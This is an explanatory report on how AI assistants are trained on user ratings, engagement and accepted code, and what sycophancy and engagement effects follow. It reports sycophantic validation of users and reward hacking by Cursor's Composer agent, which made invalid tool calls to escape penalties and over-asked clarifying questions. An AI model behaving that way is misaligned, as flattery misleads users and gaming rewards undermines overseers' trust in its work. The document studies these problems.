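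OpenAI's testers thought HH was too eager to keep people talking, which is almost the opposite habit. The two companies collected different reactions in different products, and HH's habit may have had nothing to do with the thumbs reward. But the contrast suggests that training on approval can produce different kinds of bad behavior, depending on what tends to accompany the button press, which a company may not know in advance. Han and colleagues point out that such effects are hard to check because users, rather than researchers, define what the reward measures.

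Meta's experiment shows that training a chatbot on approval can change its manner and teach it strange habits, but Meta didn't test whether the training also made the chatbot more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

### People rate agreement highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. They asked 800 people in the US to recall a real conflict with someone, such as a time they had excluded a person or made them uncomfortable. Each participant then discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a version that approved of their behavior or one that disapproved. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales:

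| Measure | Approving minus disapproving chatbot | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likely to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | −0.49 | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted it more and often described it as objective or fair.

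The preference was modest. The reported margin of error implies that the quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a random person who got the approving chatbot would give it a higher rating than a random person gave the disapproving one about 59% of the time. A single rating would therefore reveal little about whether a reply was flattering, but a reward model trained on many thousands of ratings could easily learn the pattern.

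Two further experiments with 1,605 people used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dilemma, other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. Across the three experiments, people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups' judgment about equally.

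The comparison probably makes agreement look more attractive than it would in ordinary use. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot in the live chat to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Many people would dislike hearing that for eight rounds, even if they would have welcomed gentle criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured only whether people said they would return, not whether they actually did.

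When someone asks a chatbot to settle a quarrel and then rates the reply, they are judging a response about their own behavior. A paid annotator who rates advice about somebody else's argument has less reason to want a particular answer. After the ChatGPT incident, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, and that this part of data collection is understudied.

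### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Experiments can show that agreement causes higher ratings, but they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team filtered out purely technical chats and had a Claude model grade the rest for three risks:

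- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude might confirm without evidence that a partner is manipulative, for example.
- **Distorted value judgments.** Claude might decide for users what they should care about or who is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions.** Claude might write a message to a family member that the user sends unchanged and that doesn't reflect what the user wanted to say.

The study classes these as potential disempowerment because they could weaken a person's own judgment. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. The grades reflect potential harm, since a single chat rarely shows what the person did next.

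Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers with little objection. When Claude risked distorting their beliefs, it was most often by validating what they already thought. It rarely made things up.

As the previous section described, people gave conversations with moderate or severe risks a thumbs-up more often than average, unless they had acted on Claude's advice or judgments and seemed to regret it. The team found a consistent pattern across all subject areas, so the result probably isn't due to people rating some topics, such as relationships, more generously than others, such as spreadsheets.

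Risky conversations also became more common among rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They became more common even within the riskiest subjects. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, changes in who gave ratings, or people becoming more willing to discuss personal matters.

#### Does a more general reward model stop it?

OpenAI said its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, so it matters how strongly such a reward discourages it. The Anthropic study tested this with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. The reward model then picked the best reply from groups of increasing size. If it gave lower scores to disempowering replies, they should have become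 rarer among its picks as the groups grew.

The share of these replies hardly changed. The reward model didn't noticeably encourage them, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either. In a combined reward, it would do little to offset a thumbs signal that favored them. This result is only suggestive, because the prompts weren't typical and the model that labeled the replies was sometimes inconsistent on similar ones. OpenAI's primary reward may also be stricter than this one.

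### Is the rating itself to blame?

Thumbs ratings are arguably still worth using. OpenAI says they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If ChatGPT writes a formula that returns an error, the user can see the error at once, but an annotator who never runs the formula may miss it. In Meta's data, users whose share of thumbs-down ratings on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people don't press the button at random. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted acting on its advice suggest the same.

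Reducing the weight makes the side effects smaller but doesn't remove them. Meta's chatbot repeated goodbyes turn after turn only at the higher weight, but even at the lower one it said "bye" more often and asked fewer follow-up questions.

There is also good evidence that ChatGPT was sycophantic before the April update. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases are poor evidence about the thumbs reward, because the account covers months of use and HH was the default for only a few days.

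Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy across the industry. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Reddit users can misjudge a quarrel, but the result held up when the researchers used other people's judgments. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and one was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the April update, so the thumbs reward wasn't the only source of the problem.

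OpenAI's most avoidable mistake may have been not testing for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. With a similar test, OpenAI could have compared HH with the previous version and measured what its testers had noticed. Willison thought the biggest failure was that OpenAI gave automated tests and A/B results more weight than its testers' judgment.

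But a test can't fully make up for a poor training signal. It catches only the habits somebody thought to look for, so someone still has to read the conversations. Few people would have predicted that training on hearts would make a chatbot say goodbye to a user who had just said hello. It may also help to use ratings only for some kinds of conversation, for example those about code and formulas but not those asking for personal advice. That would keep much of the information a thumbs-down gives about visible faults, but a company would need to sort conversations reliably.

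### What OpenAI did afterwards

In its May post, OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release and comment on it.
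- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes mostly concern the decision to launch. OpenAI also addressed training in its first post, saying it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT is useful to people over time, not just whether they liked a particular answer. The post includes no method or results, so outsiders can't tell what replaced the April thumbs reward or how well it works.

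OpenAI continued to train on users' preferences elsewhere. GPT-5, released that month, has a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router learns from when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. Including correctness gives some protection against answers that are popular but wrong, at least for questions whose answers can be checked.

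OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health specialists on an October 2025 update to how ChatGPT handles emotional conversations, and that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards became 65–80% rarer. When someone is in distress, meeting those standards is probably a safer target than user satisfaction. Some users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor and said they felt they had lost a friend.

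Long-term satisfaction remains hard to define. In the August post, OpenAI said it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about how long they stay. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But according to the employees, HH had increased daily returns in the A/B test, so the sycophantic version did better on this measure too. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

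A company could separate satisfaction from habit more clearly by asking people a week later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some Claude users have offered this kind of feedback without being asked, returning to say they regretted sending a message. Fewer people would answer a delayed question than click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who still believed something false might remain satisfied. But people would be answering after they had seen what happened.

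## What happens when chat and coding assistants learn from usage?

Users of assistants also produce behavioral signals when they keep chatting or leave, ask for a different reply, come back the next day, or accept a line of suggested code. Companies get this data from everyone, not just from the few who rate replies with a thumbs up or down. Its meaning depends on what the assistant is for. A developer who keeps a suggestion probably found it useful, but someone who keeps talking to a companion chatbot could be enjoying the conversation, feeling lonely, or arguing.

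### Chai rewards replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained a reward model on what its users did. They started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, in a version that had been through extra training on novels. They then tried three ways of labeling its replies:

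- A reply was good if the user kept chatting afterwards, for example by sending at least two more messages.
- A reply was good unless the user pressed the button that requests a different one.
- A reply was good if the user gave it enough stars. The app asked for a rating from one to four on 5% of replies, so this was an item survey.

The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Given the end of the conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the chance that the reply would get a good label. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself didn't change, but choosing among several replies can still make a large difference. If one reply in five is very engaging, a set of four contains at least one 59% of the time, though the reward model has to give such a reply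 the highest score for the user to see it.

Chai reported gains of up to 70% in average conversation length. A 30-day A/B test with new users compared the behavioral labels, and the table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
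| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last row means 13%.

The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. This is probably because people send extra messages for many reasons, including to correct a chatbot that has misunderstood them, whereas a request for another reply is a complaint about one particular reply. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. If those are standard errors, the first two rows differ by about two standard errors, so that gap is probably real, but the gap between the last two could easily be chance.

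Conversation length also has problems as a measure. Some conversations on Chai ran to thousands of messages, which made the average unstable, so the team counted only those with at most 100. This is sensible statistically, but it leaves out the heaviest use, where harm seems most likely. Length also depends on response speed, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3% although the replies were no worse.

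The star ratings helped less. About 84% of them were four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which could be chance. One trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the best ones. But Irvine and colleagues judged the star labels by conversation length, which favors labels based on whether people keep chatting.

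Throughout, they treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and didn't measure whether users were better off. Training for engagement also led Chai's model to end every message with a question, according to VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with the company's founder. Meta's training on hearts instead halved the number of follow-up questions.

### Meta compares several signals

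Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested more signals on BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They had 3.1 million of its replies and what users wrote next. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it, had BlenderBot write 20 replies, and kept the one the classifier scored highest.

Crowdworkers then compared that reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost. A language model labeled the other properties:

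| Signal | Lead in comparisons | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| User sounded joyful and wrote at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer made BlenderBot more provocative and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been antagonizing users into responding. Long answers from users were a better sign of quality, although angry users can also write at length. Choosing replies likely to draw joyful answers roughly halved the share of controversial replies, and people still preferred the results.

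The table makes the side effects look more certain than they are. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With samples that small, the drop to 8.5% is probably real, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and the increases in unfriendliness could be chance. Nobody chatted with the new versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether provocative replies would have kept people talking.

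The joy signal also has weaknesses. It can reward flattery, because flattery pleases people. Pang and colleagues also point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious conversations about injustice or a bad day.

### What chat companies have reported since

Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards and only chose among finished replies. Companies now update the chat models themselves and test each version on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its goals are engagement and characters that stay true to their descriptions, within safety limits. Every update goes through an A/B test with two main measures:

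- Breadth is the share of periods in which a user engages at all, such as days, averaged over all users.
- Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 50 users send 10 messages each and 50 send 100 each, an average of 55. If half of the light users leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 70, even though nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall in this case, so a company needs both measures.

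Character.AI, which also offers chatbot characters, presents longer use as a success. Blockchain News repeats the company's figures from a test of new models: time spent rose by 22%, sessions by 13%, and retention among lightly engaged users by 14%. OpenAI tracks whether people return, and the flattering GPT-4o update did well on that measure.

Retention can also rise without longer use. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a chat model on users' behavior during conversations, because retention itself provides very little training data. A user produces hundreds of messages but only one record of whether they came back. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users per group, the share of users who returned on day seven rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6, while total active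 time didn't change. As in Chai's test, bringing people back and keeping them longer were different goals. Higher retention doesn't necessarily mean that users benefited, since people can return to something that does them no good.

### Wanting an assistant and benefiting from it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that tested for this. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to build a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or sharing details about itself. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtracted to weaken it. Each participant got one of five strengths,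 from cold and formal to very warm.

Participants rated the warmer chatbots as more engaging, but the advantage shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points in the twentieth. They got somewhat bored with the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot.

In contrast, attachment grew over the month, with people reporting more sadness about conversations ending. This sadness increased faster with the warm chatbots. People who had used those versions also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future about six points higher on a 100-point scale.

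After a month, people with warm and cold chatbots had about the same emotional and social health on average. For emotional health, the margin of error excludes a difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations either way. Warmth therefore didn't measurably help, but chatting with an AI still might. People who discussed politics with the chatbot for a month had better emotional health than a separate group who had only one conversation, though the researchers didn't randomly assign people to those two groups.

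Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each of the four possible groups, so the randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

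The experiment implies that a reward model will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, because companies usually collect preferences on single replies or short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Training on retention instead might not solve this, because it could reward the attachment that grew as enjoyment faded. But participants talked to the chatbot on a set schedule, so the experiment can't show who would have come back by choice.

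The most appealing version was only moderately warm. The team rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models got warmer each year, but the typical 2025 model was still somewhat cooler than that version. Training on users' short-term preferences is a plausible cause of the warming, though the trend alone can't establish it.

### Cursor learns from accepted code

Usage is a better guide to success in coding than in chat, because a developer who accepts a suggestion usually has to make it work. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the developer's next edit. The developer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. By September 2025, the feature was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

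A model that makes too many suggestions is distracting, so it also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Cursor could have added a separate filter to hide weak suggestions. Instead, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, it trained the model itself by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, then:

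expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model gets the highest reward by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the file.

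The training calculation works properly only with suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, these figures imply that the number accepted hardly changed, so the benefit came from fewer unwanted interruptions rather than from more useful code. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487, a drop of about 30%.

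A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. This rule treats developers as dissatisfied even if they are still reading the suggestion or type out its idea by hand.

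Optimizing for acceptance also favors short, easy suggestions, such as a closing bracket. GitHub says it realized this after originally optimizing its code completion assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep. That measure favors longer suggestions. An early model trained by reinforcement learning padded its code with comments until GitHub added a penalty.

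Figures from the software company ZoomInfo fit this pattern. Its developers accepted 33% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, according to Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*. If both figures cover the same suggestions, the accepted ones were on average about half as long as the rejected ones.

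### Shortcuts in training Cursor's agent

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its agent model, which edits files and runs commands to carry out a developer's request. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests, and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

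In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to make invalid tool calls, which are badly formed requests to read a file or run a command, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained such calls. If a task has a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting it earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call removes the example from training and avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

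Composer also learned a second shortcut, which looked more like good behavior: it asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were probably useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the formula.

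Cursor argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a simulated benchmark, because people trying to get something done will object. This is true of faults they notice soon. But Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. It also usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a security flaw found months later would still have counted as a success.

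Usage hasn't replaced simulated training. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, the model has to rebuild a deleted feature, and software tests determine the reward. That training led to reward hacking too. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, adjusted the reward for its SWE-check agent using data on how long people trying early versions waited before switching away.

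### Do developers know when an assistant helps them?

GitHub has compared usage with survey answers. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to the respondents' activity. They asked how much people agreed with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot," and averaged the answers.

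The share of suggestions a person accepted was the best single predictor of that average. It was a better predictor than the share of accepted code still unchanged after 30 seconds to ten minutes, which might seem closer to usefulness. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a summary for developers, offers a reason: people didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point.

The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounted for about 6% of the variation in answers. Respondents also accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users in general. More importantly, GitHub was predicting how productive people felt. Someone enthusiastic about AI may accept more suggestions and give higher ratings without finishing any sooner.

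METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, directly measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

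| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these developers would have believed they needed 80 minutes with it when they needed 119. The margin of error on the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they reported. Experts in economics and machine learning made worse predictions than the developers.

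The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, so a developer never sees how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter or been worth the delay.

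Behavioral signals wouldn't have revealed the slowdown either. Many of the developers kept using Cursor, which a company would normally take as evidence that the product was helping. The company that makes Cursor could have seen which suggestions they accepted, but not how quickly they would have worked without the tool.

The trial is better evidence about self-report than about current tools. It covered a small group working on large projects they knew very well, and coding models have improved a lot since. METR tried to update the result with a second experiment, which began in August 2025, and published the data the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

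METR considers these figures very weak evidence and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. So developers seem able to predict to some extent where AI helps, and the missing tasks were probably among those where it would have helped most.

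Self-reported gains are far larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. People may be quickly producing things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make, such as a polished dashboard for data that only they will look at. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

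METR examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

A developer may also be right that AI saves them time but miss the extra work it creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, while time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer, and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These are trends rather than experimental results, so AI may not be the only cause. But the developer who accepts a suggestion and rates it highly often isn't the person who reviews the code or fixes it later.

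## Can a user's next message serve as a rating?

People often tell a chat assistant what was wrong with its last reply because they want a better one. For example, a user can ask the assistant to shorten a wedding toast it wrote, whereas someone who dislikes a recommended video can usually only swipe it away. Chat logs therefore contain many judgments that nobody requested, often with reasons.

The table shows one user's side of an invented conversation. The labels come from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, who sort feedback into five categories:

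| User's message | Label |
|---|---|
| "Write a two-minute toast for my sister's wedding." | First request, so no feedback |
| "This would take five minutes. Cut it by half." | Points out an error and how to fix it |
| "No, still wrong." | Points out an error only |
| "I want a toast I can read aloud in two minutes." | Rephrases the request |
| "What does the line about the lighthouse mean?" | Asks for clarification |
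| "Perfect, thank you!" | Praise |
| "What should I give them as a present?" | New request, so no feedback |

They count everything except praise as negative, although a request for clarification is mild criticism at most.

### How common is it?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 of these cases were praise.

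Later estimates vary widely, even for the same data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Excluding opening requests, 36% of messages were retries with some feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, counted only 17% of WildChat follow-up messages as negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

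Much of this spread probably comes from how each team distinguished criticism from ordinary follow-up. A request for more detail, for example, may be either. All of the teams found that praise is rare. It made up between 1% and 2% of follow-up messages in the two large WildChat counts.

Even by low estimates, users express feedback in their messages far more often than they leave thumbs ratings. *Reading Between the Lines*, Google's study of its coding assistant, found that about 7% of turns contained a negative message and 1% a positive one, roughly 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

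### Can a language model recognize it?

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model read the logs. In conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already labeled, their model flagged 134 passages as feedback. It was wrong about 76 of them (57%), and it missed 43% of the actual feedback. Many of the errors were debatable, such as a new question that could also have pointed to a gap in the previous reply. The team then ran the model on the whole collection and got about 174,000 examples, a large share of which may be mislabeled.

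Liu and colleagues improved the instructions and tested a different model on more thoroughly labeled conversations. This time 61% of the flags were right, but the model found only 36% of the feedback.

Google compared its labels with thumbs ratings. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up message. The two agreed more often than expected by chance, with a correlation of about 0.5. People who read a sample of messages agreed with the automated label 75% of the time. The system had at first labeled pasted error messages as user anger, so Google had it separate the developer's own words from the error log.

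These tests mostly measure whether a model's interpretation of a message matches another reader's. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 18% of the messages followed such a reply, so flagging messages at random would be right about 18% of the time. The best method averaged 33% across stricter and looser settings, and GPT-5.1 averaged 26%. A small model scored 32% when given only the assistant's reply, so the user's message added very little for that model.

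Context sometimes made the guesses worse. When GPT-5.1 also saw the assistant's reply, its score fell to 20%, apparently because it mistook a change of topic for displeasure. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods considerably. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER," which is more revealing when compared with the longer first request. The dataset is small, but it suggests that users often don't put their dissatisfaction into words.

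### From a complaint to a training pair

Preference training needs two replies to the same request, and a conversation contains only one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, a project led by Microsoft, create the second reply from the user's complaint:

1. GPT-4 checks each message for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision. Earlier researchers had derived these signs from conversations with thumbs ratings.
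2. When a message shows dissatisfaction, GPT-4 summarizes what the user wants, such as shorter answers.
3. GPT-4 answers the original request again, with this summary as an instruction.
4. The new reply becomes the preferred one in the pair, and the reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one.

This produced 20,281 pairs from about 149,000 WildChat conversations. In another version, the model in training writes both replies itself.

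Jin and colleagues at Meta gave the model the complaint and had it revise its faulty reply. They also summarized each user's preferences from past conversations and trained the model to use the summary. Both teams then applied direct preference optimization to the pairs.

The models improved a lot, but both teams also trained comparison models without the complaints. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by a language model. AlpacaEval is a standard set of requests, and the last row uses conversations from WildChat users:

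| Test | Before training | Trained without complaints | Trained with complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi: Phi 3 on AlpacaEval | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Shi: LLaMA 3 on AlpacaEval | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Shi: Qwen 2 on AlpacaEval | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Jin: Llama 3.1 on AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin: Llama 3.1 on WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

Comparison models trained without the complaints achieved most of each gain. Shi and colleagues' comparison models learned from replies that GPT-4 wrote and ranked for a different set of prompts. Jin and colleagues' comparison model learned from new replies it wrote without seeing the feedback. The complaints made the clearest difference in the last row, which measured how well replies suited the people who had complained.

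The first training results from conversational feedback also show little benefit from the feedback itself. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on replies that users had praised, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model 78% of the time. Training on randomly chosen chats gave 75%. The starting model hadn't been trained to chat, so almost any conversation would have helped.

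Jin and colleagues also tested cleaner feedback. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems and had simulated users point to the faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But these complaints were based on human labels of each step, and real users may object to a correct step.

### When complaints make the model worse

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps beyond showing which replies failed. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies and trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on them. These are the results with WildChat data, where higher scores are better:

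| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, fresh replies | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, fresh replies | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, replies using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

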